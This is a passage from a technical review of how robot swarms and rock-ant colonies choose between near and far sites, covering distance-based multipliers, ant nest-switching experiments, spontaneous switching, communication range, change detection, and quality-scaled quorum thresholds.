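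### What the drones have to know

The correction requires more of a drone than the earlier remedies do, because each drone must know the distance to its own site. The designer must also supply the smallest and largest distances in advance.

The choice of d_min does not affect the relative influence of two sites, because it cancels out of the ratio M₁/M₂ = d₁/d₂. If a designer sets d_min to 50 metres when the nearest site is at 150, every multiplier triples, but the near site's is still 1/2.33 of the far site's. Drones then influence one another three times as strongly, while they discover and abandon sites as before. This matters because the honeybee model can lock in to an inferior option when signalling is strong relative to independent discovery.

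A mistake in the largest distance, d_max, has a more visible effect. Suppose the designer sets it to 1,000 metres when no site lies beyond 500. After a routine visit, supporters of the near site would need 164 seconds instead of 78 before they advertise, and supporters of the far site would need 120 instead of 60. The balance between the sites hardly changes, but the cycle takes about twice as long. The wait after a first discovery grows far more, because search time rises steeply with distance. According to the fitted curve, a drone that has just found the near site would wait about nine times as long.

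Setting d_max too low is worse for accuracy. For a site beyond d_max, the formula gives a negative wait, which in practice means no wait. With d_max at 250 metres, supporters of the near site would be ready to advertise after 35 seconds and supporters of the far site after 42, so the near site would regain its advantage. A designer who is unsure should therefore guess high and accept a slower group. Drones with a fixed search range, like the simulated ones, have a natural value for d_max, but a group exploring a building or a cave may not.

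The distance to a drone's own site is easy to obtain in a simulation where drones fly in straight lines at constant speed. Cody and colleagues acknowledge that real drones do not fly at constant speed. A headwind or a detour around an obstacle lengthens the trip without changing the distance, so a multiplier based on distance would undervalue a site that is close but hard to reach. Measured trip time would be a better basis for the multiplier, because a site loses influence the longer its drones are away from the hub.

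Errors in the measurement directly affect the decision, because the multiplier and the quality have equal weight in the product Mᵢqᵢ. A drone that overestimates its distance by 10% signals as if its site were 10% better. Random errors of this kind tend to average out over many drones, but an error shared by all supporters of a site, such as one caused by a steady headwind on the way there, does not. It would favour or penalise the site for as long as the group deliberates.

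## Can a group drop an early choice when a better option turns up late?

The remedies so far are meant to stop a group from favouring the near site while it decides. A group could instead let the near site lead at first and switch when reports of a better site arrive. This is hard for simple robots. Under copying, an opinion cannot return once no agent holds it, and under cross-inhibition a consensus on the worse option is stable. Rock ants, however, regularly switch to a better site.

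### A poor nest in the way of a good one

Franks, Hardcastle and colleagues (2008), in *Can ant colonies choose a far-and-away better nest*, set up a choice that favoured the worse nest as strongly as possible. In long arenas less than 20 centimetres wide, they put a poor nest 30 centimetres from the colony's old home and a good nest further along the same line, so scouts were likely to find the poor nest first. Both nests had the same floor area. The good one had a narrow entrance and a red filter that made it dark to the ants, while the poor one was bright and had an entrance twice as wide. Each trial began when the experimenters took the roof off the old nest.

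| Distance to the good nest | Colonies in the good nest after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 60 cm | 18 of 18 |
| 90 cm | 18 of 18 |
| 285 cm | 16 of 18 |

Cai and Lynch used the result in the last row as a benchmark for their simulations. In that test, the good nest was 255 centimetres beyond the poor one and more than nine times as far from home. The same 18 colonies took part in the first two tests and could have benefited from practice, but the third test used 18 new ones.

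When 15 other ant colonies chose between two identical poor nests at 30 and 120 centimetres, 14 took the nearer one, so the ants did not simply prefer distant nests. Distance decided the choice when the nests were equal, but even a ninefold difference in distance rarely outweighed the difference in quality.

### Moving by way of the poor nest

Franks and colleagues could follow the moves of 44 colonies that ended up in the good nest. Only 14 went there directly. The other 30 first carried some nestmates or brood into the poor nest. Some of these moved completely into the poor nest before moving to the good one, but most carried to both nests at once, then stopped carrying to the poor nest and emptied it.

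Rock ants normally start carrying one another only after a nest has reached its quorum, so these colonies had already begun to act on the worse choice when they reversed it. Most of the robot groups described so far have no comparable step.

Redirecting a move takes extra time, though the evidence for this is thin. Across the tests at 60 and 90 centimetres, the good nest filled more slowly when the colony also used the poor one, but the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.046) and was not significant at either distance alone.

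In return, the detour may protect the colony. Ants and brood waiting in a roofless nest are exposed during every trip that the carriers make, but they are sheltered while they wait in the poor nest. Suppose the colony has N items to carry and its carriers can move n of them at a time. If d₁ is the distance from the old nest to the poor one and d₂ the distance from there to the good one, Franks and colleagues calculate that

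exposure by way of the poor nest / exposure on the direct route = (d₁ + d₂ · n/N) / (d₁ + d₂).

If the carriers can move a tenth of the colony at a time, stopping at the poor nest cuts total exposure to 55% of that of a direct move when the good nest is 60 centimetres away, and to 19% when it is 285 centimetres away. The poor nest does not have to be on the route for the stop to help. If it is 30 centimetres away in the opposite direction and the good nest is at 60, the same reasoning gives 65%.

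These figures are upper limits on the saving, since the formula assumes the whole colony moves into the poor nest before any ants go on to the better one. Colonies that carried to both nests at once would have saved less. Nobody measured exposure in the experiment, and the stop could be a useful by-product of early recruitment.

### Why continued searching is the likeliest explanation

Franks and colleagues considered three ways ants could escape a poor nest nearby. Ants might wait longer before recruiting to it, or require more nestmates inside it before they start carrying. Or scouts that have found only a poor nest might keep looking for another, at any stage of the move.

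Rock ants are known to hesitate longer over poor nests than good ones when both are equally far away. In these experiments, though, colonies that had found a nest were not significantly slower to start tandem runs (slow trips in which one ant leads another) when the nest was poor. The researchers also cite unpublished modelling by a colleague in which searching for alternatives favoured better nests much more strongly than hesitation did.

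The data give little support to a larger quorum either. If ants had required more nestmates in the poor nest, the interval between the first tandem run and the first carrying should have been longer there, but it was not. Franks and colleagues instead take the uniform interval as a sign that the colony had made its main choices before carrying began. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the 30 colonies that carried nestmates into a nest they later left.

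Continued searching can explain both direct and redirected moves with a single rule. It also fits experiments that the same laboratory published in 2007. The researchers added a better nest only after the ants had begun carrying nestmates to a mediocre one, and colonies could still redirect the move. The two nests were equally far from home.

Further evidence of switching is less clear. When Franks and colleagues put the good nest at 90 centimetres instead of 60, the ants took longer to discover the poor nest, although it was still 30 centimetres away, and their first tandem runs to it tended to start later. The researchers suggest that some potential recruiters were switching to the good nest, leaving fewer to recruit for the poor one. But the arena was also longer, at 180 centimetres instead of 80, which gave scouts more room to get lost and could explain the delays.

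The main reason to think the ants in the 2008 experiments kept searching is therefore that the other explanations are weak. Researchers had to follow individual ants to test directly whether they kept searching.

### Do individual ants compare nests?

An ant could leave a poor nest because she has seen a better one, or because the poor nest falls below her own internal standard. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, which found that colonies chose equally well when no ant could compare nests, also recorded what the ants did. Each ant wore a tiny radio tag, and a reader at each nest entrance opened a door for seven seconds when it detected an ant that was allowed in. In half of the trials, an ant that had entered one nest could not enter the other until the colony began carrying.

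Ants that had visited the poor nest and then found the door to the good one closed made 4.3 further visits on average for every attempt to enter. Ants that went from the poor nest to the good one and could enter it made only 2.3, and were likely to stay there. So ants that had experienced only the poor nest kept searching, as *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* would lead one to expect from ants with a fixed standard.

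*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* tested the standard more directly. Six colonies, with 752 tagged ants in total, chose between one good nest and two poor ones. The test relied on ants that found the good nest and then a poor one on their own, and then visited another nest before the colony reached its quorum. An ant that compared nests should go back to the good one. An ant that merely rejected the poor nest and kept searching should be equally likely to find the good nest or the second poor one, since both were equally far away.

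Only 20 ants met these conditions. Eleven returned to the good nest and nine found the other poor one, almost exactly the even split expected by chance. If ants returned to the good nest 70% of the time, eleven or fewer out of 20 would still do so in about one experiment in nine. If they returned 80% of the time, this would happen in only about one experiment in a hundred. A strong tendency to compare nests is therefore unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out a weak one.

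When each ant judges nests against a fixed standard, a colony can redirect its move even though no ant knows that a better nest exists. Scouts gradually leave the poor nest because it doesn't meet their standard, and they stay at the good nest once they find it. Recruitment then increases the difference in scout numbers between the two nests.

A weakness of the rule is that a scout stops searching at the first nest that satisfies her, even if another is better. Variation between ants reduces this problem. If their standards were spread evenly between qualities of 0.5 and 1.0, 60% of them would keep searching after finding a nest of quality 0.7, 30% after one of 0.85 and none after a perfect one. The tagged ants did seem to differ in a lasting way. Of 38 ants that the researchers could follow closely through two moves, 11 switched or tried to switch between nests in the first move, and 6 of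 those did so again in the second. Only 5 of the other 27 switched in the second.

A rule of this sort could help the drones in the running example. Suppose all 200 have settled on the near site and copy one another, and each drone searches on one trip in a hundred instead of returning to its site. With a 28-second cycle, some drone sets out to search about every 14 seconds. If every search ends with the drone adopting a site, about a quarter of the searchers will adopt the far one, according to the discovery curve that Cody and colleagues fitted. A new supporter of the far site would then arrive about every 55 seconds. Each has about a 30% chance of eventually converting the group, so one that succeeds would arrive after about three minutes on average. Under cross-inhibition, most of these new supporters would lose their opinion before recruiting anyone.

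### Switching sides at random

Robots can also keep exploring without any standard of quality. Prasetyo, De Masi and Ferrante (2019), in *Collective decision making in dynamic environments*, simulated groups of up to 10,000 agents that used the weighted voter model to choose between two equally accessible sites. After 12,000 simulated seconds, the researchers swapped the sites' qualities and ran the simulations for another 28,000 seconds.

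A group of 100 agents choosing between sites of quality 1 and 3 agreed on the better site and stayed there after it had become the worse one. By then no agent backed the other site, so none could switch to it by copying.

One remedy was spontaneous switching, in which each agent, after copying a neighbour, changed to the other site with a small probability p. This keeps a few agents on the unpopular site, so the group can recover. The table gives the long-run result for site qualities of 1 and 1.05, calculated from the researchers' equations for a very large group. The last column is measured from the swap and assumes the group had settled by then.

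| p | Support for the better site once settled | Time until half the group backs the new best site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.5 hours |
| 0.001 | 98% | 2.1 hours |
| 0.005 | 91% | 1.1 hours |
| 0.02 | 74% | 0.5 hours |

Groups that adapt faster reach smaller majorities. Prasetyo and colleagues found this pattern across 50 simulated runs per setting and judged values of p around 0.001 a good compromise.

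Small groups do worse than the equations predict. In a group of 1,000 with p = 0.0001, some agent switches spontaneously about every 18 minutes. When the qualities are this close, a lone supporter of the better site converts the group only about 5% of the time, so one who succeeds appears about every six hours. In a group of 10,000, one appears about every 40 minutes. This probably explains why the simulated groups of 1,000 adapted after long, unpredictable delays, while groups of 10,000 with the same p adapted at similar times in every run.

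The other remedy was to include stubborn agents, called zealots earlier in this report. Prasetyo and colleagues split them equally between the sites. When 20% of a group of 10,000 were stubborn and the qualities were 1 and 1.05, the group stayed close to an even split. With ten stubborn agents, groups of 1,000 and 10,000 agreed on the better site and switched after the swap. A group of 100 with ten stubborn agents did not reach a clear majority.

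The copying equations explain why the number of stubborn agents matters. At these qualities, five stubborn supporters of the worse site keep roughly 100 other agents on it at any time, because the difference in quality is too small to draw them back quickly. Those 100 are 1% of a group of 10,000 and about a tenth of a group of 1,000. In a group of 100, the five supporters leave about 40% of the group on the worse site. With qualities of 1 and 3, agents return to the better site so quickly that stubborn agents do little harm even when they make up 5% of the group.

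Stubborn agents need less tuning than spontaneous switching and gave more predictable response times in small groups, but adjusting p lets a designer choose between speed and a large majority. Both remedies work only if agents know where the other site is, because an agent cannot switch to an undiscovered site and a designer cannot assign stubborn supporters to it.

### Hearing from fewer neighbours

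More communication can make it harder for a group to drop an early choice. Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, studied robots that start without knowing how many sites there are or where they lie. The robots wander through the arena, and each remembers a single site. Two rules let them switch to sites they find. Under the compare rule, a robot that finds a better site than its own adopts it with a probability that depends on the new site's quality. Under the resample rule, it has a small fixed probability of adopting any site it finds, without comparing.

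In the main test, the whole group had settled on a site of quality 0.7 when a site of quality 0.8 appeared. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each combination of group size and communication range. When every robot could communicate with every other, no group of more than ten robots switched. Groups with a shorter range were more likely to switch, although a very short range slowed them down. Groups did best when each robot had an intermediate number of neighbours. Experiments with 50 Kilobots supported the simulations, and the effect also appeared when simulated robots followed the local majority instead of one neighbour.

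This happens because a robot that hears about the new site must travel there and measure its quality before it can recruit others. If it is surrounded by supporters of the old site, one of them will probably inhibit it before it has recruited anyone. A robot with few neighbours has a better chance of finishing its trip. It also often meets only one robot at a time, so how often each robot advertises matters more than how many robots support its site.

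Aust, Talamali and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring*, repeated the test in a setting where they could control this delay. They simulated 50 Kilobots on a floor of blue and yellow tiles. All the robots initially believed that blue was more common, although yellow now was. A newly recruited robot took 15 readings of the floor, four seconds apart, and its advertising grew stronger as it collected them, so it needed a minute to reach full strength. In a fully connected group, supporters of blue could send it messages twice a second, and it updated its opinion every two seconds, so it would normally receive opposing messages long before it had finished.

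As in the 2021 study, a longer communication range made adaptation less likely. The effect vanished when the robots sampled quickly, because well-connected groups could then spread new information fast. A short range therefore helps only groups in which recruits are slow to become recruiters. The search for a distant site fits that condition unusually well, because measuring that site takes the longest trip.

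Aust and colleagues also found that robots with few neighbours adapted only if they sampled slowly. Quick estimates were noisy, and sparse groups did not correct the errors. When the researchers removed the noise from the estimates, sparse groups adapted at any sampling speed. The researchers observed this effect only in simulation, and their equations could not explain it because they contain no noise. They ran 30 simulations per setting and counted a group as adapted if more than 70% of it backed yellow on average over five minutes.

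These results seem to conflict with those of Prasetyo and colleagues, who found that the density of agents made no difference over a wide range. Their agents copied one neighbour at the end of each advertising period, however many neighbours they had. In the two Kilobot studies, robots could change their opinion whenever a contrary message arrived, so each extra neighbour made an interruption more likely. The different update rules probably explain the conflict. Even in Prasetyo and colleagues' simulations, adaptation failed at very low densities, where agents often had nobody to copy.

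A hub may already provide some of the benefit of a short communication range, because a drone flying to the far site receives no messages and so can't be inhibited during the trip. The interaction delay of Cody and colleagues has the opposite effect, because in a group that has already settled, a lone supporter of the far site would have to wait silently in the hub among nearly 200 drones that support another site.

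### Noticing that something has changed

The methods so far keep a group slightly undecided at all times. A robot could instead commit fully and start again only when its own readings suggest that its environment has changed. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule for robots that judge whether a floor has more black or more white tiles.

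Each robot estimates the share of white tiles, f, from its own readings and from those it receives. With every reading C, which is 1 for white and 0 for black, it also updates two running totals:

H ← max(0, H + C − f − δ)

L ← max(0, L − C + f − δ)

Here δ is half the smallest change the designer wants to detect. While the share of white tiles stays the same, both totals drift down towards zero. H climbs if the share rises, and L climbs if it falls. When either total passes a threshold, the robot discards its estimate and its decision and starts again.

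A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. Siemensma and colleagues calculate the threshold from the chance of a false alarm that the designer will accept over the whole mission, which was 60% in their main test. Five robots that share every reading collect roughly 1.5 readings per second in total, and at that rate the formulas give a threshold of about 11. After the share of white tiles rises from 0.3 to 0.7, H climbs by about 0.35 per reading and reaches the threshold in about 20 seconds. After a change of 0.1, it climbs by only 0.05 per reading and takes over two minutes. Lowering the accepted chance of a false alarm to 0.5% would roughly double both times.

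Each setting was tested in 100 physics-based simulations, each 20 minutes long with a change halfway through. All five robots could receive messages from one another. The table compares the rule with an earlier method that stores every reading and searches the whole record for a change.

| Change in the share of white tiles | New rule: average delay | New rule: alarms that were real | Stored readings: average delay | Stored readings: alarms that were real |
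|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 s | 65% | 21 s | 20% |
| 0.2 | 49 s | 55% | 50 s | 20% |
| 0.1 | 131 s | 52% | 93 s | 13% |

The delays exclude changes that the robots missed. When the change was smallest, the new rule detected 88% of changes and the older method detected 98%. With eight robots and short-range communication, the older method also gave fewer false alarms. The older method's main drawback is memory. It needed 82 kilobytes for 600 readings, but a Kilobot has only 32 kilobytes. The new rule needs about 40 bytes.

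Even with the new rule, a third to a half of the alarms were false, and each one made a robot discard a good estimate. False alarms were more common when tiles of the same colour were clumped, because a robot crossing a clump sees a long run of one colour. Siemensma and colleagues reduced this problem by letting robots take readings further apart when successive readings were too alike. They also removed the positive feedback that the original method uses to bring robots into agreement, because it causes lock-in. Their robots still tend to reach similar conclusions because they share readings, but a robot that disagrees with the majority is not pushed to change its view.

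### How far a late discovery resembles a new option

A group that has settled on the near site can't tell whether the first report of the far site describes a new site or one that was there all along, because in both cases one agent holds an opinion that nobody else shares. Neither copying nor cross-inhibition depends on how long a site has existed, so whatever helps a group adopt a new site should also help it adopt one that it found late.

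The 2021 test by Talamali and colleagues comes closest to the distance problem, because the old site keeps its quality when a better one appears. In the simulations of Prasetyo and colleagues, the old site gets worse at the same moment that the other gets better. The old site's supporters measure it again and advertise it less, which weakens the majority. A near site of quality 0.7 never loses quality, so its supporters keep advertising it as strongly as before.

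Change detection would do little for a late discovery, because it responds to changes in what a drone measures, and the drones that keep visiting the near site would measure 0.7 every time. It would help if the near site deteriorated. To react to a far site, a drone would have to visit it first, and that visit would already give it the information that change detection is supposed to provide.

A far site also stays hard to find. When a new site appears at the same distance as the old one, agents keep discovering it independently, and they can replace supporters that the majority silences. If the new site is farther away and four times as hard to find, there are far fewer discoveries. Its supporters also spend longer away from the hub, so remedies that rely on a small flow of dissenters would need more of them, or more time, than the published tests with equally accessible sites suggest.

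The far site has one advantage, which is that it exists throughout the decision. The first report of it may therefore arrive before the group has settled, when a few supporters have much more influence. Most of the ant colonies in the 2008 experiments seem not to have settled when the good nest gained support. They had begun carrying to the poor nest but had not finished.

If the group has already moved, its distances to the other sites change. A drone group that has settled at the near site is 150 metres from its old hub. The far site is now 200 metres away if both sites lie in the same direction from the old hub, and 500 metres away if they lie in opposite directions. In the first case the early choice has brought the group closer to the better site, as the poor nest did for the ants. In the second, the far site is at the edge of the drones' search range. Rock ants also sometimes find a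 better nest after they have settled, and they leave an intact nest if the new one is sufficiently better.

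## Does requiring a larger quorum for poorer options help?

Rock ants can leave a poor nest after they have started moving into it, but most robot groups cannot reverse a decision once they act on it. The quorum, the level of support at which agents treat the decision as made, therefore matters a lot for robots because it determines when they stop deliberating. If the near site reaches its quorum before reports of the far site have spread, the group settles on the near site, even if the far site is better. Requiring more supporters at a poor site than at a good one should delay the wrong decision without delaying the right one, and in simulations it mostly does.

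### Why the size of the quorum matters

Masuda and colleagues explain that a quorum requires several individuals to separately find an option suitable before the group acts on it, so one mistaken agent cannot commit the whole group. A larger quorum pools more judgements but takes longer to fill.

A quorum also keeps the group together. Zhao, Su and Lynch (2021), in *Lack of Quorum Sensing Leads to Failure of Consensus*, modelled ants choosing between two new nests without a quorum. In each round, an ant at a new nest either stays and tries to recruit or goes to the other nest. She is more likely to stay at the better nest, but she can always leave. Once she has left the old nest, the other ants no longer affect where she goes, so the colony spreads over both nests in fixed proportions. The paper proves that the chance of consensus falls exponentially towards zero as the colony grows. Its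 upper limit on this chance is loose for real colonies. With 60 active ants and two nearly equal nests, the limit is 61%, but the true chance in the model is tiny because 60 ants moving independently would all have to end up in the same nest.

Under a quorum rule, ants commit to a nest and stay there once they find enough others in it. If the quorum is too small, both nests may reach it and the colony splits. If it is too large, both may fail to reach it. Preliminary results by Zhao and colleagues suggest that a quorum of 25% to 50% of the active ants is enough for consensus with two nests. In their model, ants discovered both nests equally easily. When one nest is closer, a quorum that produces consensus can still unite the colony on the poorer one.

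### Judging a quorum from close encounters

*Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (Pratt, 2005) gives the evidence that rock ants judge a quorum by how often they meet. In a large nest, where ants meet less often, more ants must be present before they switch to carrying. According to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, an ant seems to need about two minutes to judge whether a nest has reached its quorum, and the threshold can change with the urgency of the move. *Collective decision-making in microbes* reports that when a honeybee scout finds around 10 to 15 others at a site, she returns to the swarm and makes a piping signal that prepares it for take-off.

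Ants also seem to adjust the threshold to the size of their colony. In *Colony size affects collective decision making*, colonies that the researchers had split used a lower quorum than full-size colonies, but one that was the same proportion of colony size. The ants may be comparing the populations of the new and old nests.

Simulated robots often count the neighbours within their sensing range, but this count is noisy because agents sometimes crowd together by chance. If eight agents wander about a site of ten by ten squares, a robot in the middle that senses a block of five by five squares will detect two of them on average. It will detect four or more about 11% of the time, and six or more only about 0.4% of the time. Since the robot can check every second, a threshold of four would soon produce a false quorum. Raising the threshold to six makes false quorums much rarer.

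### A threshold that falls as quality rises

Cai and Lynch built this idea into a full decision rule in 2022. They simulated 100 agents on a grid of one-centimetre squares. Each agent moved one centimetre per second and sensed others up to two squares away.

An agent is uncommitted, favours a site, or is committed to one. In each case it is either in the home nest or active outside it, which makes six states. The agents move between them as follows:

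1. Most uncommitted agents wait in the home nest, and about a tenth explore at any time. Explorers follow a random walk in which most steps are short and a few are very long.
2. An explorer that comes within range of a site accepts it with a probability equal to the site's quality. It then favours that site.
3. Supporters alternate between the site, where their presence builds the quorum, and the home nest, where they recruit. By the published transition rates, about a tenth of them should be at the site at any time, although the article's text puts the share at 90%.
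4. A supporter that hears about another site visits it and switches only if the new site is better. A supporter that meets nobody for five average round trips gives up its site.
5. An agent that senses enough others at a site commits to it. Any agent that meets a committed one commits as well. Half of the newly committed agents go home to spread the news and the other half look for stragglers, and then they all move to the site.

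No step leads out of the committed state, so a single quorum usually decides the outcome. The number of agents needed is

threshold = q_max − (q_max − q_min) · quality, rounded down,

where q_min and q_max are limits that the designer sets. Cai and Lynch used 4 and 7. With these limits, a site of quality 0.3 needs six agents, one of 0.6 needs five and one of 0.9 needs four. For comparison, they also ran groups with a fixed threshold of four, which they meant to represent earlier models.

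Steps 2 and 4 favour better sites even without the scaled threshold. Agents accept a site of quality 0.3 only a third as often as one of 0.9. Supporters of a worse site can never win over supporters of a better one, though they can under copying and cross-inhibition. When both sites were 30 centimetres from home, nearly all the agents chose the better one, however close the two were in quality. The quality checks are therefore probably enough when distances are equal, and the scaled threshold matters when the near site could fill up before agents learn of the far one.

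Earlier modelling also suggests that individual judgement can matter more than the quorum. *An agent-based model of nest-site selection in a mass-recruiting ant* simulated a different ant species, and in that model each ant's standard for accepting a nest affected speed and accuracy more than the quorum threshold did.

Cai and Lynch's fixed-threshold and scaled-threshold groups shared all their other rules, so comparing them isolates the effect of the threshold. The comparison does not show how much a scaled threshold would help agents that change their opinions without checking quality. Groups of such agents can lose supporters of the far site to the near one while they wait for a larger quorum.

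### Far sites and sites in the way

In their first tests, Cai and Lynch copied the layout of the experiments with real ants. A poor site of quality 0.3 lay 30 centimetres from home, on the way to a good site of quality 0.9 that was two, three or nine times as far away. They ran 100 trials per setting, and defined accuracy as the share of agents that chose the best site and decision time as the time until every agent had arrived at the site it had committed to.

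The scaled threshold was significantly more accurate than the fixed one, and decision times were similar. At nine times the distance, it was also more accurate than the real colonies.

In a second set of tests, the good site was two to nine times as far from home as the poor one, which lay either between home and the good site or on the opposite side of home. The scaled threshold was more accurate at every distance when the poor site was on the opposite side. When the poor site was in between, the scaled threshold was significantly better if the good site was at least three times as far away.

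In the in-the-way layout, groups with the fixed threshold finished sooner than the others when the good site was at least five times as far away, but they were less accurate, probably because many of them stopped at the poor site, which takes less time to reach.

The scaled threshold did not solve the problem of through traffic. At most distances, groups still did worse when the poor site was in the way than when it was on the opposite side, because agents passing through can still reach a threshold of six if enough of them are there at once.

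Groups rarely split in any of these tests, with at most two split decisions in each set of 100 trials.

An earlier model, in *A Spatially Dependent Probabilistic Model for House Hunting in Ant Colonies* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2021), used the same idea without moving agents through space. It made distant nests harder to find, lowered the quorum from 15% to 9% as a nest's quality rose from 1 to 4, and had better nests attract more recruiting. In the more accurate of two versions, simulated ants chose a nest of quality 4 over a nearer one of quality 1 in 99.5% of cases when it was twice as far away, 95.7% when it was three times as far, and 83.5% when it was nine times as far.

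When the two nests were equally poor, however, only 81.5% of simulated colonies chose the nearer one, compared with 93% of real colonies. Cai and colleagues found that making the far nest easier to find improved the first set of results but worsened these. In the 2022 simulations, accuracy in this control test was above 99% with either threshold. The 2021 study did not compare its sliding quorum with a fixed one, so its results do not show what the quorum contributed.

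It is unclear whether real ants use such a rule. The 2021 article states that they do and cites the 2008 experiments by Franks and colleagues, but the timings in those experiments gave the idea little support. In 2022, Cai and Lynch listed the question as future work.

### What the higher threshold costs

The first drawback is that the group decides more slowly when no better option exists. With two sites of quality 0.3, the scaled threshold took significantly longer than the fixed one because each site needed six agents instead of four. Cai and Lynch consider it reasonable to hesitate over a poor option. That makes sense if the group can wait, but a group that urgently needs shelter would lose time and gain nothing.

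A small group might wait much longer. If a tenth of supporters are at the site at any time, a group of 40 has about four agents there even when everyone supports it. Six agents would be there only by chance, and they would also have to be within range of one another. A threshold that grows with the size of the group, as the ants' quorum seems to, would reduce this problem.

The second drawback is lower accuracy when the near site is almost as good as the far one. Cai and Lynch put a perfect site 60 centimetres from home and a site of quality 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 halfway along the route. Accuracy fell significantly as the qualities became closer. They attributed this to the smaller difference between the thresholds, and noted that choosing the worse site matters less when the two are similar.

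The scaled and fixed rules gave the same results for 0.9 against 1.0 because, with quorum limits of 4 and 7, both require four agents for every site with a quality above two thirds. Agents accept a near site of quality 0.9 three times as often as one of 0.3, so the better site gains supporters faster, which may also contribute to the drop in accuracy.

In the running example, the near site has quality 0.7 and the far site 1.0, so both would need a quorum of four agents under the published limits. Those limits would not help the drones, even though the near site is worse by 0.3. A larger group could use wider limits. The table shows how wide they would have to be in the earlier example with 10-second stays in the hub, where the near site starts with five supporters and the far site with three, and the near site gains supporters faster. The table assumes that drones can count supporters exactly.

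| Quorum for a perfect site | Near site's support when the far site reaches it | Upper limit needed | Quorum for a site of quality 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 30 | 22 |
| 12 | 30 | 76 | 56 |
| 24 | 75 | 195 | 143 |

The required quorums rise quickly because the near site's lead keeps growing while the group waits. A small quorum for good sites therefore needs the least correction, but if it is only six supporters, chance could easily decide which site reaches its quorum first. A large quorum for good sites is less sensitive to chance, but 143 of the 200 drones would then have to support a site of quality 0.3 before the group could move, even if it were the only site available.

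The scaled quorum gives the far site longer to overcome the near site's advantages in discovery and travel time, but it doesn't remove those advantages. If no drone finds the far site, the extra time is wasted.

### Letting urgency set the pace

A group that must shelter from an approaching storm may prefer a quick decision to a good one. Cai and Sofge (2019), in *An Urgency Dependent Quorum Sensing Algorithm for N-Site Selection in Autonomous Swarms*, gave simulated agents an urgency level u between 0 and 10, which the designer calculates from the situation. In their equations, urgency changes how quickly the agents find sites and gather there but, despite the title, not the number of agents in a quorum.

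The share of uncommitted agents that explore is u/10, so at urgency 5 half of them are out searching. An agent that finds a site of quality v accepts it with probability

½(u/10 + v),

apart from some sensing error. At urgency 1, agents accept a site of quality 0.9 with probability 0.5 and one of quality 0.3 with probability 0.2. At urgency 9, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Agents accept both sites more readily, but the better one's advantage shrinks from 2.5 times to 1.5 times. More supporters also stay at their site, where they build a quorum, and fewer compare sites in the home nest.

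Cai and Sofge tested choices among two, three and four sites in an arena 4.5 metres square. The highest accuracy was 99.98% and the shortest decision time was 4.4 minutes. These figures presumably come from opposite ends of the urgency scale, because the model trades accuracy for speed. Groups split more often when urgency was high, which Cai and Sofge attributed to a lack of communication. At urgency 10, uncommitted agents that leave to explore no longer return to the home nest, so they have little chance to hear about other sites.

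Urgency affects every site in the same way, so it cannot correct environmental bias. High urgency would probably make the bias worse, because agents accept poor sites more readily and the nearest site attracts many agents first. A designer could combine the two rules by lowering q_max as urgency rises, so that a group would require a large quorum for a poor site only when it had time to wait. Neither study tested this combination.

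### Reconsidering after the quorum

Another approach is to keep the quorum small and let agents reopen the decision. *Quorum Sensing Re-evaluation Algorithm for N-Site Selection in Autonomous Swarms* (Khurana and Sofge, 2020) describes such a rule. Agents in earlier models abandoned inferior sites for good, but these agents remember rejected sites at a reduced value that can recover, an idea borrowed from the way ants' scent trails evaporate. If the chosen site's value drops below another site's after the quorum is reached, committed agents become uncommitted and look for the next best site.

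The simulations had 50 agents choose among two to five sites, with a quorum of five agents and 100 trials per setting. Once agents had sensed a quorum, the chosen site lost 0.3 of its value. If it was then worth less than another site, its value dropped to zero.

| Number of sites | Accuracy without re-evaluation | Accuracy with re-evaluation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 0.16 |
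| 3 | 80.7% | 93.9% | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 89.0% | 0.0086 |
| 5 | 80.6% | 93.8% | 0.0004 |

With three or more sites, choosing either of the best two counted as correct. Random choice would score 67% with three sites and 40% with five, so the 80.7% for three sites without re-evaluation is only 14 percentage points above chance. The trials without re-evaluation also appear to have left the chosen site's value unchanged. If so, the two columns compare different tasks as well as different rules.

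Re-evaluation added about 100 milliseconds to the average decision. The agents moved at 10 pixels per second, so they would have travelled only one pixel in that time. The figure probably measures the computer's running time and is little help in estimating how much longer a real group would take.

Khurana and Sofge gave closer sites higher values, so the nearest site was the best at the start of every trial and the study does not test negative bias. Like change detection, the rule would do little when a better site is discovered late, because a near site that keeps its quality never triggers it.
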